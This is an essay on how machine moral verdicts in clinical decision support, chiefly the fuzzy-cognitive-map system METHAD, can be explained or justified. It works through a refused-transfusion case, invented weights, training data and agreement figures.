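# Justifying and explaining machine-generated moral judgements in clinical decision support

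## What a machine moral verdict is, and what would count as a reason for it

A machine moral verdict is the judgement a program returns, given the facts of a medical case, on whether a treatment ought to go ahead. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) presented a prototype of such a program, METHAD, whose output runs from 0 (strongly opposed to the intervention) to 1 (strongly in favour). Suppose a woman is bleeding heavily after an accident. She is an adult, she understands that she will probably die without a transfusion, and she refuses one because she is a Jehovah's Witness. A doctor enters her prognosis, her capacity to decide and her wishes, and a program using this scale returns 0.13, which is firm advice not to transfuse.

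The advice is probably right. Most ethicists, as Meier and colleagues note, hold that doctors must not override such a serious refusal by a competent patient, even if she will die of it. But the doctor cannot tell from the score whether her refusal produced it. If the score is low because the transfusion was unlikely to save her, the program would favour transfusing the next patient who refuses but has better odds. There is evidence for this worry. Until its developers added training cases in which autonomy is decisive, METHAD scored the treatment of competent patients who refused it 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists did. The doctor would also want to know what the program could not take into account, such as a relative who answers every question on the patient's behalf, and which change in the facts would have reversed the advice. The patient's husband, waiting in the corridor, will ask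 why nobody is giving her blood, and a score of 0.13 does not explain that.

The meaning of the number varies from system to system. Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, put 60 short dilemmas to five language models (systems trained to continue text) and had each return a yes or a no, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a reason. In their study, 0.97 beside a "no" means the model is nearly certain that the proposed action is wrong, whereas 0.97 from METHAD means strong support for treating. Mitsuyama and colleagues also compared the reasons in seven cases where all five models had answered no, and in two of them the main justifications differed materially. Seven cases is a tiny sample, but two are enough to show that models can reach the same verdict for different reasons.

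### Decision support and ethics committees

Programs of this kind belong to clinical decision support. In *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, Sutton, Pincock and colleagues (2020) describe the traditional form as software that matches a patient's characteristics to a computerised knowledge base and presents an assessment or recommendation to the clinician, who then decides. A common example is a warning that two prescribed drugs interact. Some systems apply if-then rules written by people. Others use patterns that a computer extracted from data, and Sutton and colleagues note that the logic behind these systems' recommendations is hard to understand. This matters legally in the United States, which exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. According to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, one condition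 is that the software must be intended to let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them. A program that outputs only a number, such as 0.13, gives them no basis to review.

So far, people have made moral verdicts. In hospitals, clinical ethics committees advise on morally difficult cases. Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust's *Clinical ethics* lists typical cases for a group of London hospitals: patients who cannot give or withhold consent, the withdrawal of treatment from the critically ill, and patients who have left written directives. The American Medical Association (AMA) wants committees to have members with diverse expertise, include at least one person from the community, and advise rather than decide. Nobody has to accept a committee's recommendation, but physicians who depart from one should explain why.

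Committees also take time and money. Meier, in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, notes that they require labour and are sometimes slow to reply, and *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations* adds that even a small consultation service has to recruit, fund and manage specialised staff. The delay matters when a doctor has only minutes to treat a bleeding patient, and together with the expense it makes up most of the practical case for using a program.

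### Principles, cases and coherence

METHAD, like much of the writing on machine verdicts, takes its moral vocabulary from the four principles of medical ethics that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed in 1979. Beneficence is the doctor's duty to promote the patient's welfare, non-maleficence is the duty not to inflict harm, respect for autonomy is the duty to respect the patient's own choices and values, and justice concerns the fair distribution of health care. The principles have no fixed ranking, and each holds prima facie, meaning that it is binding unless another outweighs it in the case at hand.

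When principles conflict, somebody has to weigh them, and Beauchamp and Childress set conditions for doing so. Anyone who overrides a principle needs good reasons for preferring the other one, a realistic prospect of achieving the aim, and no morally better alternative. They must also infringe the overridden principle as little as possible, limit the bad effects, and treat everyone affected impartially. In the transfusion case, beneficence favours giving blood, since it would probably save the patient's life, and autonomy opposes it. Forcing blood on her has a realistic prospect of success. But there is no minor way to infringe her refusal, because the transfusion is the whole of what she refused, and the doctors may still have drugs and surgery to stop the bleeding. Autonomy therefore far outweighs beneficence here. Beneficence can prevail if blood loss has left her confused, or if the patient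 is six years old and the parents are the ones refusing, because much less of the patient's own autonomy is then at stake.

Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, write that autonomy often takes precedence when the four principles conflict. This is compatible with the principles having no ranking, as long as "often" describes what tends to result from weighing them. A program that had learned the precedence of autonomy as a rule would misjudge the case of the confused patient.

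Weighing principles is only one way to reach a moral conclusion. Another is reasoning from comparable cases, known as casuistry. A casuist might start from a case on which nearly everybody agrees, such as a competent man who refuses the amputation of a gangrenous leg, and ask whether the transfusion case differs in any way that matters. Refusing a transfusion may look less reasonable because it is a much less drastic procedure than an amputation, but the man's right to refuse never seemed to depend on how drastic the operation was. In reflective equilibrium, a term from the philosopher John Rawls, one compares judgements about cases with general principles and revises whichever seems less secure until they fit together. A doctor who finds it intolerable to let this woman die would have to give up either that reaction or the principle that competent refusals are binding, and might first look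 at what each choice implies for other patients.

The method of moral reasoning affects what would count as a reason for the verdict of 0.13. For someone who weighs principles, the weights are the reason, or a large part of it. A casuist would want to see the earlier case and how it compares with this one. Someone seeking reflective equilibrium would treat the verdict as one more judgement to test against the rest. Meier and colleagues concede that casuistry and other approaches suit some problems better, and they would confine METHAD to settings where guidance from the principles is appropriate anyway.

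### Explanation, justification and faithfulness

An explanation is an account of what produced an output or a decision. For example, a surgeon gave a patient blood because the hospital's emergency protocol calls for it. A justification consists of the reasons the decision is right or acceptable, whatever produced it. In the same case, the justification is that the patient was unconscious, nobody knew of any objection, and she would otherwise have died.

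People who write about "explainability" often conflate explaining a recommendation with justifying it. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) quotes a definition from Amann and colleagues that requires a person to be able to reconstruct why a system made its predictions, and another from Chen and colleagues that includes the ability to "adequately justify the rationale" behind a recommendation. A tool can meet the first definition without meeting the second. For example, a complete trace of how a program came to recommend transfusing a competent patient who had refused would explain the recommendation but not justify it.

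Philosophers draw a related distinction between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is what moved someone to act, and a normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of the act, whether or not it moved anyone. If a doctor switches off a ventilator because the ward needs the bed, and the patient had asked the day before for it to be switched off, the need for the bed was the motivating reason and the patient's request was a normative one. For a program, the closest equivalent to a motivating reason is whatever in the computation produced the output, and it is not obvious that this counts as a motivating reason.

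Some models make it easier than others to find out what produced an output. An interpretable model has parts that people can understand directly. Hildt describes a tool for diagnosing adult attention deficit hyperactivity disorder that contains rules of this sort: an interview score above the threshold gives a "yes", but a patient with several signs of overlapping conditions, such as bipolar disorder or anxiety, is referred to a senior psychiatrist. A post hoc explanation uses a second method to account for an opaque model's output after the model has produced it. Hildt's example is a study in which Shad and colleagues used three neural networks to grade Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. They then applied LIME, a method that fits a simple model around a single prediction, to highlight the brain regions that influenced that prediction.

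A faithful explanation names the factors that actually produced the output, so a LIME image is faithful only if the network responded to the regions it highlights. LIME is an approximation and may highlight the wrong regions. In the Alzheimer's study, it highlighted partly different regions for each of the three networks, although all three had an accuracy above 82% on the test scans. Hildt finds this counterintuitive, since medical knowledge suggests the regions should be the same each time. The images alone don't show whether the networks really rely on different tissue or LIME misdescribes at least one of them.

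An explanation can justify a moral verdict without being faithful to how the program reached it. Suppose the program returns 0.13 with the sentence "she is competent and has refused", when in fact her age lowered the score. The sentence is unfaithful, but it is still an excellent reason not to transfuse her. Much of the disagreement about these systems is about whether a clinician may be satisfied with a good reason that the program did not use.

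### Verdicts, diagnoses and predictions

Doctors already have opaque tools, which raises the question of why a moral verdict needs reasons. Hildt discusses a system, tested by researchers in Copenhagen, that monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest and raises an alert without explanation. On recorded calls, it recognised a larger share of the arrests than the human dispatchers did, and faster. The researchers could establish this because there was a fact about whether each patient had gone into cardiac arrest, and the records contained it. Diagnoses can generally be checked too, by a biopsy or the later course of the illness, so a long record of correct diagnoses can stand in for an explanation, at least up to a point.

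The outcome does not confirm or refute a moral verdict in this way. The woman might die after the doctors respect her refusal, or live after they force the blood on her, but neither outcome would show that transfusing her was right.

A pathologist can label an image of tissue as healthy or abnormal, but Meier and colleagues write that ethically difficult situations rarely have "objectively correct" solutions. For their training data, they settled on the kind of answer that ethics committees give, while granting that even committee decisions are not morally objective. An accuracy figure for moral verdicts therefore measures agreement with particular people. Mitsuyama and colleagues set no reference answers and warn against reading a model's confidence as the probability that it is morally correct. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) reports that individual models decide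 very consistently on repeated queries, even in cases that sharply divide physicians, but this consistency could as easily be a fault as a merit.

A moral verdict also differs from a prediction of what a patient would choose. The best-known proposal for making such predictions is the Patient Preference Predictor, which would estimate what a patient who can no longer decide would have preferred, using the patient's characteristics and circumstances and data on what treatments people want. *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* (Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues, 2023), a systematic review in *BMC Medical Ethics*, collects the arguments about this and similar tools. Supporters say that relatives who decide for a patient often fail to choose what the patient would have wanted, and that a prediction could ease their burden. Critics say that correlations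 with a person's social group are a poor substitute for that person's own values, that preferences are too unstable for any model to predict well, and that a hospital might skew the predictions to suit its budget.

Researchers can test a model's preference predictions by asking people what they would want and counting how often the model is right. But even a correct prediction leaves a moral question open. If a model gives an unconscious man an 80% chance of wanting surgery, and his daughter is sure that he would refuse, somebody has to decide whether to follow the prediction or the daughter. The woman who refuses blood is awake and has said no, so in her case there is nothing to predict.

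### Which systems exist

Benzinger and colleagues searched four databases in September 2022 and included 44 papers that argued for or against using AI in clinical ethical decisions. Twenty of these were commentaries, and only one paper was based on empirical research. The papers discussed five tools. Three would predict preferences: the Patient Preference Predictor, an algorithm for resuscitation decisions in emergencies, and an "autonomy algorithm" that would draw on health records and social media. A fourth would assess risk to remove bias from the selection of patients for major surgery. The fifth, METHAD, is the only one that returns a verdict on whether to treat. It was also the only one that existed as working software, and its makers had used it only in hypothetical settings. MedEthEx, a program from 2006, never got beyond the testing stage.

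This was largely a debate about proposals, and mostly about two of them. The papers cluster around 2014, when the first articles on the Patient Preference Predictor came out, and 2022, the year of METHAD. Patient autonomy dominated the arguments. Most of the papers did not mention transparency or explicability, although these are among the most common principles in AI ethics. Benzinger and colleagues think the topic is highly unlikely to be irrelevant. It may have been left out partly because so many of the tools were preference predictors, which people can judge by how often they are right, without asking for reasons. METHAD cannot be judged this way, and according to the review there is no agreed measure of quality even for human ethics advice, so nobody has a baseline to compare a machine against. The review's search also closed about two months before ChatGPT was released, and none of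 the five tools is a language model of the kind that anyone can now ask for a moral verdict and an argument for it.

People disagree about where the justification for such a verdict could come from. One view is that an inspectable model itself contains the reasons, because people can see how much weight it gave to the patient's wishes and to her survival. Another is that the machine should state its reasons in words, so that clinicians, ethicists and patients can argue with them. A third view is that people must supply the justification themselves, regardless of how the program worked. And some think clinicians should not rely on machine moral verdicts at all, however good the reasons given for them.

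## How a case becomes a number: the METHAD system

METHAD is a good test of whether the reasons for a model's judgement can be found inside the model, because its developers chose the design partly so that people could inspect it. It is a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of named concepts, or nodes, joined by weighted links. A program repeatedly updates the nodes' values until they settle. The map has only 21 nodes and 54 links. People assigned the nodes their meanings, such as autonomy and beneficence, and the ethicists on the team advised on which nodes should influence which. By contrast, a deep neural network that analyses medical scans has thousands or even millions of units with no meanings assigned by people.

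Meier and colleagues also considered explicit rules, for example that doctors should follow the preference of any adult with full capacity. Rules are even easier to read than a map, but their true-or-false conditions are a poor fit for ethics consultations, which involve matters of degree. The developers also expected that covering every interaction between the factors in a case would take a long list of convoluted rules. The drawback of choosing the map was that it at first got cases like the transfusion case wrong, which the rule about capable adults would have settled at once.

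### What the doctor enters

The doctor, alone or with the patient, answers 20 questions about the patient and the proposed treatment. The first questions cover the patient's current health and what would probably happen without the treatment. The program needs this baseline because an extra month of life may be a marginal gain for one patient and an extremely good result for another.

For beneficence, the doctor enters how much the treatment might lengthen the patient's life, how much it might improve its quality, and how likely each effect is. Some treatments improve one but worsen the other (dialysis prolongs life but makes it less pleasant), so the patient can use a slider to show which matters more. For non-maleficence, the doctor enters how much the treatment might shorten or worsen the patient's life, how likely that is, and how willing the patient is to take the risk.

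Some of the numbers entered into METHAD are already judgements. The program has no built-in questionnaire for quality of life, so clinicians choose one that suits the illness and enter the score. Meier and colleagues point out that people who have never had a disability often underestimate the quality of life of those who have one. A doctor who guesses the score instead may therefore set it too low for a patient who uses a wheelchair, and no weighting of principles will correct that error.

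The questions on autonomy follow the order in which clinicians usually look for a patient's wishes. The doctor enters whether the patient is of age and rates their capacity to decide as full, moderate, marginal or absent. Clinicians usually make a yes-or-no judgement of capacity, and the developers call the finer scale experimental. If capacity is impaired, the next source is an advance directive, and after that a surrogate. The doctor rates how well the directive fits the present decision and how well the surrogate knows the patient's wishes. If nobody knows what the patient would want, the verdict is supposed to depend on benefit and harm alone.

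The map has 21 nodes, and several of them represent the principles and the output. Too few remain for each of the 20 answers to have its own node, so the system must combine some answers before entering them into the map, perhaps the size of a benefit with its likelihood.

### From the answers to the output

Every link has a weight between −1 and 1. The link from capacity to autonomy is positive, since more capacity means more autonomy to respect. The link from a loss in quality of life to non-maleficence is negative. To update a node, the system multiplies the value of each node that links to it by the weight of that link, then adds the results. An S-shaped function maps the sum to a new value between 0 and 1, which is passed on to the nodes it links to.

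Meier and colleagues describe the update in words. Their description fits the oldest of three standard formulas that Felix, Nápoles and colleagues (2017), in *A Review on Methods and Software for Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, set out, which comes from Kosko, who first proposed these maps:

$$A_i^{(t+1)} = f\Big(\sum_{j \neq i} w_{ji}\,A_j^{(t)}\Big), \qquad f(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(x-h)}}$$

Here *A* is the value of a node, *t* counts the updates, and *w* is the weight of the link from node *j* to node *i*. The function *f* is the S-curve. Its slope, λ, sets how steeply it rises, and its offset, *h*, is the sum at which the node's value is 0.5.

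A common variant adds the node's own previous value to the sum. *Interpretable Synthetic Medical Tabular Data Generation for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) uses a formula of this kind in fuzzy cognitive maps that produce artificial patient records. Felix and colleagues prefer this variant for nodes that no other node influences. Under Kosko's formula, such a node has a sum of zero, so the value the doctor entered would be lost at the first update unless the program held it fixed.

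The program repeats the updates until the values stop changing, but they may never do so. Felix and colleagues describe maps that cycle through the same few states and others that never repeat a state. In either case the program halts after a set number of updates and uses the last values, which may be partly unreliable. The review also reports a concern about maps that can settle into either of two states, because a tiny difference at the start could then lead to a different result, which would be hard to justify. Meier and colleagues say only that METHAD runs until it stabilises. It then reports the value of the output node. For their evaluation, they counted 0.5 or more as approval of the treatment and anything lower as advice against it.

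### A worked example with invented weights

A much smaller map, with invented structure, weights and inputs, is enough to show the arithmetic. Its four inputs stay fixed. For the woman who is refusing blood, they are the benefit of treatment (1), its harm (0), the patient's capacity (1) and her refusal (1). The other five nodes start at 0, and the S-curve has a slope of 10 and an offset of 0.5. For simplicity, a node for expected harm, which counts against treating, replaces METHAD's node for non-maleficence.

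| Node | Incoming links and invented weights | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | benefit × 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Expected harm | harm × 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Autonomy | capacity × 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Binding refusal | autonomy × 0.4; refusal × 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Output | beneficence × 1; expected harm × −0.7; binding refusal × −0.7 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.13 |

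At the first update, beneficence receives 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, which the S-curve turns into 0.98. The output receives nothing, because the nodes that feed it were all still at 0. At the second update, beneficence reaches the output at nearly full strength, but the node for a binding refusal had only risen to 0.27 because the information about her capacity had not yet reached it. The output's sum is about 0.79, and its value rises to 0.95, which is strong support for transfusing her. At the third update, the refusal reaches the output at 0.95. The sum falls to 0.98 − 0.7 × 0.01 − 0.7 × 0.95, or about 0.31. The output drops to 0.13, and a fourth update changes none of the values.

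METHAD's output follows a similar course. *METHAD*, the project's web page by Meier, Hein and colleagues, presents a competent patient who refuses life-saving treatment. The output first spikes because of the enormous medical benefit, then falls once the refusal has taken effect. In the invented map, the spike occurs only because capacity affects the output through one more link than benefit does. METHAD's spike may have the same cause, because its autonomy node can pass its value to a further node that represents whether to follow the patient's preference.

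Another case is an unconscious man whose wishes nobody knows. An operation would almost certainly prolong his life but would very probably leave him in severe, lasting pain. Benefit is 1, harm is 0.9, and capacity and refusal are both 0. The node for expected harm settles at 0.96 and the one for a binding refusal at 0.01. The output is 0.127 for him and 0.133 for the woman, and both round to 0.13.

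The doctors would need to do different things next for each patient. If they find a way to control the man's pain and harm falls to 0.2, his score rises to 0.99. Painkillers wouldn't affect the woman's score, but it would rise to 0.95 if she became too confused to decide and her capacity fell to 0. Somebody who sees only the score of 0.13 can't tell which of these facts to monitor.

The verdict also depends on the update formula, so anyone reading the weights needs to know the formula too. In the variant formula, the five computed nodes also add their own previous values. With the same weights and inputs, the refused transfusion then ends at 1.00 instead of 0.13, because the output briefly reaches 0.95 and that value feeds into the next one and keeps it high. A developer who used the variant would train different weights, though.

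### Learning the weights

METHAD's developers used a genetic algorithm, a search method that loosely imitates evolution, to set all 54 weights instead of choosing them by hand. The program starts with a pool of random sets of weights. It runs the training cases through the map with each set and checks how close the outputs come to people's answers. It then breeds new sets from the best ones, and at intervals it changes some weights at random. It stops when performance reaches a target or has not improved for a certain number of generations. *Automatic Generation of Individual Fuzzy Cognitive Maps from Longitudinal Data* (2022) describes a version that starts with 100 random sets, chooses among them with a probability proportional to their success, and stops after at most 100,000 generations.

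A search like this scores a set of weights by its final outputs. METHAD's training answers concern only whether to treat, so they don't directly push the beneficence node towards the value an ethicist would give beneficence in that case. The search is also partly random, so two runs can end with different weights. People can compare the learned weights with what ethicists would expect, but a match wouldn't settle whether the weights amount to reasons.

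Meier and colleagues took the answers from cases of the kind that go to ethics committees. They rejected court judgments because courts consider factors that are irrelevant to ethics, and what is legal is not always ethical. They rejected surveys of the public because no survey could convey the detail of a clinical case. To reduce the influence of local habits, they took 69 cases from published collections rather than from their own hospital's committee. The largest group, 14 cases, concerns withholding or withdrawing treatment. Another 13 concern advance directives and consent in adults, 11 concern consent in minors, 11 concern refusals, and only three concern mental health.

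For each case, the team entered the inputs and a label, the answer the program should learn to give. The published source often suggested a solution. Where it didn't, the institute's own ethics team specified what clinical ethics committees would most likely decide. Some labels are therefore predictions by METHAD's makers about what a committee would say, which is a weakness beyond the general limits of committee verdicts as a standard.

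The team also added variations of the original cases, each with one value changed. If the same patient appears once with capacity and once without, and the labels differ, only capacity can account for the difference. This helps with a small dataset because many facts vary together in the original cases.

### Why justice is missing

METHAD leaves out the fourth principle, justice, because people disagree about how to distribute health care fairly. Utilitarians would put resources where they do the most good overall, egalitarians would stress equal access, libertarians would emphasise individual freedom, and communitarians would emphasise the welfare of the community. Countries differ too. Meier and colleagues contrast Britain's National Health Service, which makes treatment available to everyone and relies heavily on cost-effectiveness, with the more libertarian tradition in the United States.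 National guidelines for allocating intensive-care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic also differed widely.

Meier and colleagues did not want to build one of these positions into a pilot. METHAD judges each patient separately, and the user must decide whether a treatment is too expensive or someone else needs it more. So if two patients need the last intensive-care bed, the program could return 0.97 for both. Neither score would be wrong by METHAD's standards, but they would not help the hospital decide who gets the bed.

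In *Automating Justice*, Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022) consider any algorithm that omits justice to be unethical, and they argue that social, economic and historical circumstances can't be separated from the other facts that bear on an ethical decision. The second point seems right to me even when the decision concerns only one patient. Suppose a man needs months of follow-up care after an operation and cannot afford it. His doctor will enter a smaller expected benefit than for a richer man with the same disease, so his score will be lower even if nobody mentions money.

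METHAD did not necessarily need a node for justice. Adding one would have required a theory of fairness, and hospitals that reject the theory would have had good grounds for rejecting the program. But the developers could have been clearer that the inputs can still reflect inequality without the node.

### How often METHAD agrees with ethicists

To test the program on cases it had not seen, the developers split the dataset in three different ways, each time using two thirds for training and one third for testing, with the same mix of case types in both parts. Because the search was partly random, they trained ten models for each split and averaged the results.

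On the training cases, the outputs differed from the labels by 0.11 on average and fell on the same side of 0.5 as the ethicists' answer 92% of the time. On the test cases, the average difference was 0.23 and the agreement was 75%. So in one of every four unseen cases, the program approved a treatment that the ethicists opposed, or the reverse. Meier (2026), in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, calls this a good result for a first pilot but far too low for clinical use.

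The two measures can conflict. Meier and colleagues give the example of an output of 0.45 and a label of 0.6, which count as a disagreement although the numbers are close. An output of 0.55 counts as agreement with a label of 1.0, although the output is nearly neutral and the label is emphatic.

Agreement also varied a great deal by type of case:

| Type of case | Cases | Agreement in training | Agreement in testing | Mean error in testing |
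|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% | 0.18 |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% | 0.17 |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% | 0.22 |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% | 0.23 |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% | 0.25 |
| Request for or provision of futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% | 0.32 |
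| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% | 0.30 |

The order is unreliable because some categories contain so few cases. The three mental health cases are spread over three splits, so each test set contains about one, and the 27% has a spread of 33 percentage points in either direction. The figure for futile treatment rests on nine cases and has a spread of 27 points. The table does support the conclusion that the overall 75% is no guide to how the program will do on a particular kind of case.

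The developers themselves say that the gap between training and test results is to be expected with so little data. Two thirds of 69 is 46, so before the variations were added there were fewer training cases than weights to learn. A search can then find weights that fit the peculiarities of the training cases but don't carry over to new ones. The variations help, but a case and its near copy contain much less information than two unrelated cases. The article doesn't mention whether the developers kept all the variations of a case on the same side of the split. If they didn't, some of the test cases were not new to the program, and 75% overstates how well it does on new cases.

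The 75% needs a baseline for comparison. If the labels were evenly divided between treating and not treating, a program that always gave the same answer would score 50%. A program that always gave the more common answer would score higher as the division became more uneven. A second team of ethicists would be a more useful comparison, since it would show how often trained people disagree about the same cases, but the developers did not include one.

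### Why it favoured treating people who refused

The early version's scores for competent patients who refused treatment were 0.3 to 0.6 too high because of the training cases. In many of them, a treatment promised a large gain in length of life with negligible side effects, and treating was the right answer. Meier adds that patients usually want such treatments, so autonomy and medical benefit favored the same decision in the vast majority of cases. There were too few refusals for the search to produce a system in which autonomy can override everything else.

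The invented map shows why a few cases are not enough. Changing the weight of a binding refusal on the output from −0.7 to −0.5 barely moves the score for a competent patient who agrees to the transfusion, from 0.95 to 0.97. For the woman who refuses, the score rises from 0.13 to 0.51, which is just enough to count as approval of transfusing her against her will. If nearly all the training patients agree to treatment, the search can get this weight wrong with almost no loss of fit, so a map can match the labels very well on average and still be dangerously wrong about her.

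The developers added variations in which autonomy is decisive, so a set of weights that ignored refusals would do badly in training. This correction appears to have worked. In the published results, agreement is highest for refusals, and in the example on the project's web page, the final output is against treatment.

But they could correct this error because they already knew the right answer. Informed refusal is about the most settled question in medical ethics, so any ethicist who tried the program would notice the mistake. The same kind of gap in the training cases could distort the verdict on a patient with marginal capacity whose old advance directive only partly fits the situation. Ethicists might well disagree about that patient, and then nobody would notice that the score was off or know which variations to add.

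### What a clinician cannot tell from the score

METHAD's users cannot tell from the score alone which principle prevailed. The developers can plot how the values change over the updates for each case. A doctor who sees a high value for beneficence and a final score of 0.13 at least knows that something outweighed the benefit.

The score also doesn't measure how certain the program is. Meier and colleagues present the scale from 0 to 1 as an advantage over a plain yes or no, since a value near the middle can alert users to a borderline case that needs more scrutiny. Sometimes it will, but a value near the middle can also come from bad training. If the label for a competent refusal was 0.1, the early version would have returned something between 0.4 and 0.7, which makes the case look hard when most ethicists think it is easy. A middling score can even mean that the program has no information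 to work with, because a node that receives no input takes the value 0.5 in a map whose S-curve has an offset of 0. One way to estimate certainty would be to run a new case through all ten models from a split and see how far their scores differ, but a single score doesn't show that variation.

The doctor also has no way to enter some facts about a case. Meier and colleagues discuss this problem as omitted-variable bias, using the example of a version of METHAD without a field for loss in quality of life. It would learn to recommend treatment whenever the patient consents and the gain in life expectancy is large enough, even if the patient would spend the extra year in excruciating pain. They chose their 20 inputs because these came up repeatedly in case discussions, and they accept that only larger clinical trials will show whether special circumstances require more.

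METHAD may miss the influence of a relative who answers for the patient, since none of the questions that Meier and colleagues describe covers pressure from the family. If the doctor enters that the woman refusing blood has full capacity and has clearly refused, the score is the same whether she is speaking for herself or is afraid of her brother.

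## The view that an inspectable model supplies its own reasons

A doctor who sees only a score of 0.13 lacks the map that produced it, which METHAD's developers have. On the first view of where the justification could come from, the doctor should look at the map too. It shows which considerations affected the verdict and how strongly, and people who can read it can accept these as reasons or dispute them.

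### What people can check in the map

The view's main attraction is that the explanation is faithful to the computation. Unlike a neural network with LIME, a fuzzy cognitive map needs no second method to explain its output. If the links show that the woman's refusal lowered the score, then it did, because the program computed the score by following those links. Language models can generate fluent arguments for their verdicts, but Meier points out that these arguments may not give the reasons the model produced that answer.

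An ethicist can also check the map before running any cases through it. Meier and colleagues suggest comparing the direction and strength of the learned links with what ethicists would expect. If training had produced a negative link from capacity to autonomy, so that patients who understood more had less say, an ethicist could spot the error. Strength is harder to check, because few ethicists have an opinion on whether that link should be 0.6 or 0.8, and its effect on the verdict depends on the other links between it and the output. Meier and colleagues' agreement figures cover only the verdicts, so they don't show how many of the learned weights ethicists would endorse.

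People can look at a plot of the nodes' values for a single case. In one of the developers' examples, a patient with limited capacity asks for a treatment that is unlikely to prolong her life and would probably make it worse. Her wishes dominate at first, and then the output turns against treatment as the lack of benefit takes effect. A committee can see from this that her request counted and what outweighed it. However, the layout of the links may be the only cause of the shift, as with the spike for the refused transfusion, even though the plot looks like somebody changing their mind.

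People who disagree with the map can edit it. The developers can add, delete or alter nodes and links to suit local culture or law. For instance, they would remove age as an input in places where a young person's right to consent doesn't depend on reaching the age of majority. Meier and colleagues treat this control, along with transparency, as part of procedural justice, the fairness of how a decision is made. They cite research in which people cared as much about a fair process as about a fair outcome, whether or not they agreed with the result. They concede that METHAD will inevitably be more opaque than a good discussion among skilled ethicists.

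### When a committee rejects the advice

Ethicists may not deserve that concession. Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, argue that people often have strong moral intuitions without knowing where these come from or how much each factor contributed. They hold that good decisions in clinical ethics must be both right and transparent, which means that patients receive an explanation in terms of the relevant values and their weights. They doubt that a program trained on committees' decisions can be more accurate than committees, but they think it could make committees more transparent. If the program shows its weights, committee members can compare their own reasoning with them.

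An inspectable model can help even if the committee rejects its advice. In their example, a program recommends a course of action and shows how much weight it gave to autonomy and to beneficence. The committee decides that beneficence should count for more in this case. Because the members know where they disagree with the program, they can look for a further reason to give beneficence that weight and include it in their recommendation. Without the program, they might have told the patient only that treatment seemed best on balance.

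The invented map from the worked example shows what this involves. Suppose a man with dementia refuses antibiotics that would almost certainly cure his pneumonia. The doctor enters 1 for benefit, 0 for harm, 0.6 for capacity and 1 for refusal. Beneficence settles at 0.98 and the node for a binding refusal at 0.80, and the output is 0.30, which is advice against treating him. The committee thinks he should have the antibiotics because the benefit is so large. The link from beneficence to the output already has the maximum weight of 1, so the members give beneficence relatively more weight by weakening the link from a binding refusal. Changing that link from −0.7 to −0.5 raises the output to 0.68.

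But with that weaker link, as in the earlier example, the program also approves transfusing the competent woman who refuses blood. If the committee doesn't accept that, it has to say how the two patients differ, and the obvious answer is that the man understands his situation less well. If the members rate his capacity at 0.4 instead of 0.6 and keep the weights the same, his score rises to 0.84 and hers stays at 0.13. They first thought that beneficence deserved more weight, but their reason is now that his capacity is too low for his refusal to bind the doctors. His family can assess that reason, and might dispute it by describing how clearly he talked about antibiotics last week.

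So Demaree-Cotton and colleagues' argument works here, although not quite as they describe it. They write as if the program weighted the principles separately in each case, but METHAD's learned weights are the same for every patient, and only the node values vary. A committee that wants beneficence to count for more in one case must therefore dispute an input, propose a change that affects every patient, or point to a fact that the map leaves out. This is a useful discipline that committees don't always impose on themselves.

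Demaree-Cotton and colleagues hope the program will help clinicians communicate "the actual reasons behind their decision", but this hope faces a more serious difficulty. If people have as little insight into their intuitions as the argument assumes, a committee that has to explain why it departed from the program may invent a respectable reason afterwards. The family would receive a normative reason, but perhaps not the motivating one. The program could also pull the committee towards its weighting. Rahimzadeh and colleagues warn about anchoring, the tendency to rely on the first piece of evidence one sees, however weak. Committees could reduce this risk by writing down their own view before they look at the program's output.

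Some disagreements will remain even then. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues mention Charlie Gard, a British baby with a rare genetic disease, and ask whether three months of painful intensive care would be worth a tiny chance of an acceptable quality of life. Even if its own judgement were wrong, a program could usefully show which weightings favour ending treatment in such a case and which favour continuing it. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues call the result rational dissensus, in which people still disagree but know what they disagree about.

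### Rules learned from judged cases

An inspectable model can use a rule instead of weights. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, which learned a rule that people can read as a sentence. It dealt with a single dilemma, in which a competent adult has rejected a clinician's recommended treatment and the clinician must either accept the decision as final or try again to change the patient's mind.

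MedEthEx gives each of these two actions a value for three duties. For non-maleficence, the values run from −2 (the action will probably cause severe, preventable harm) to +2 (it will probably prevent severe harm). The values for beneficence use the same range for improvements in the patient's quality of life. For autonomy, trying again always gets −1, and accepting the decision gets +2 if the clinician believes the decision is fully autonomous and +1 otherwise. A fully autonomous decision must rest on sufficient understanding and be sufficiently free of external constraints, such as pressure from other people or a lack of money, and of internal ones, such as pain or irrational fears.

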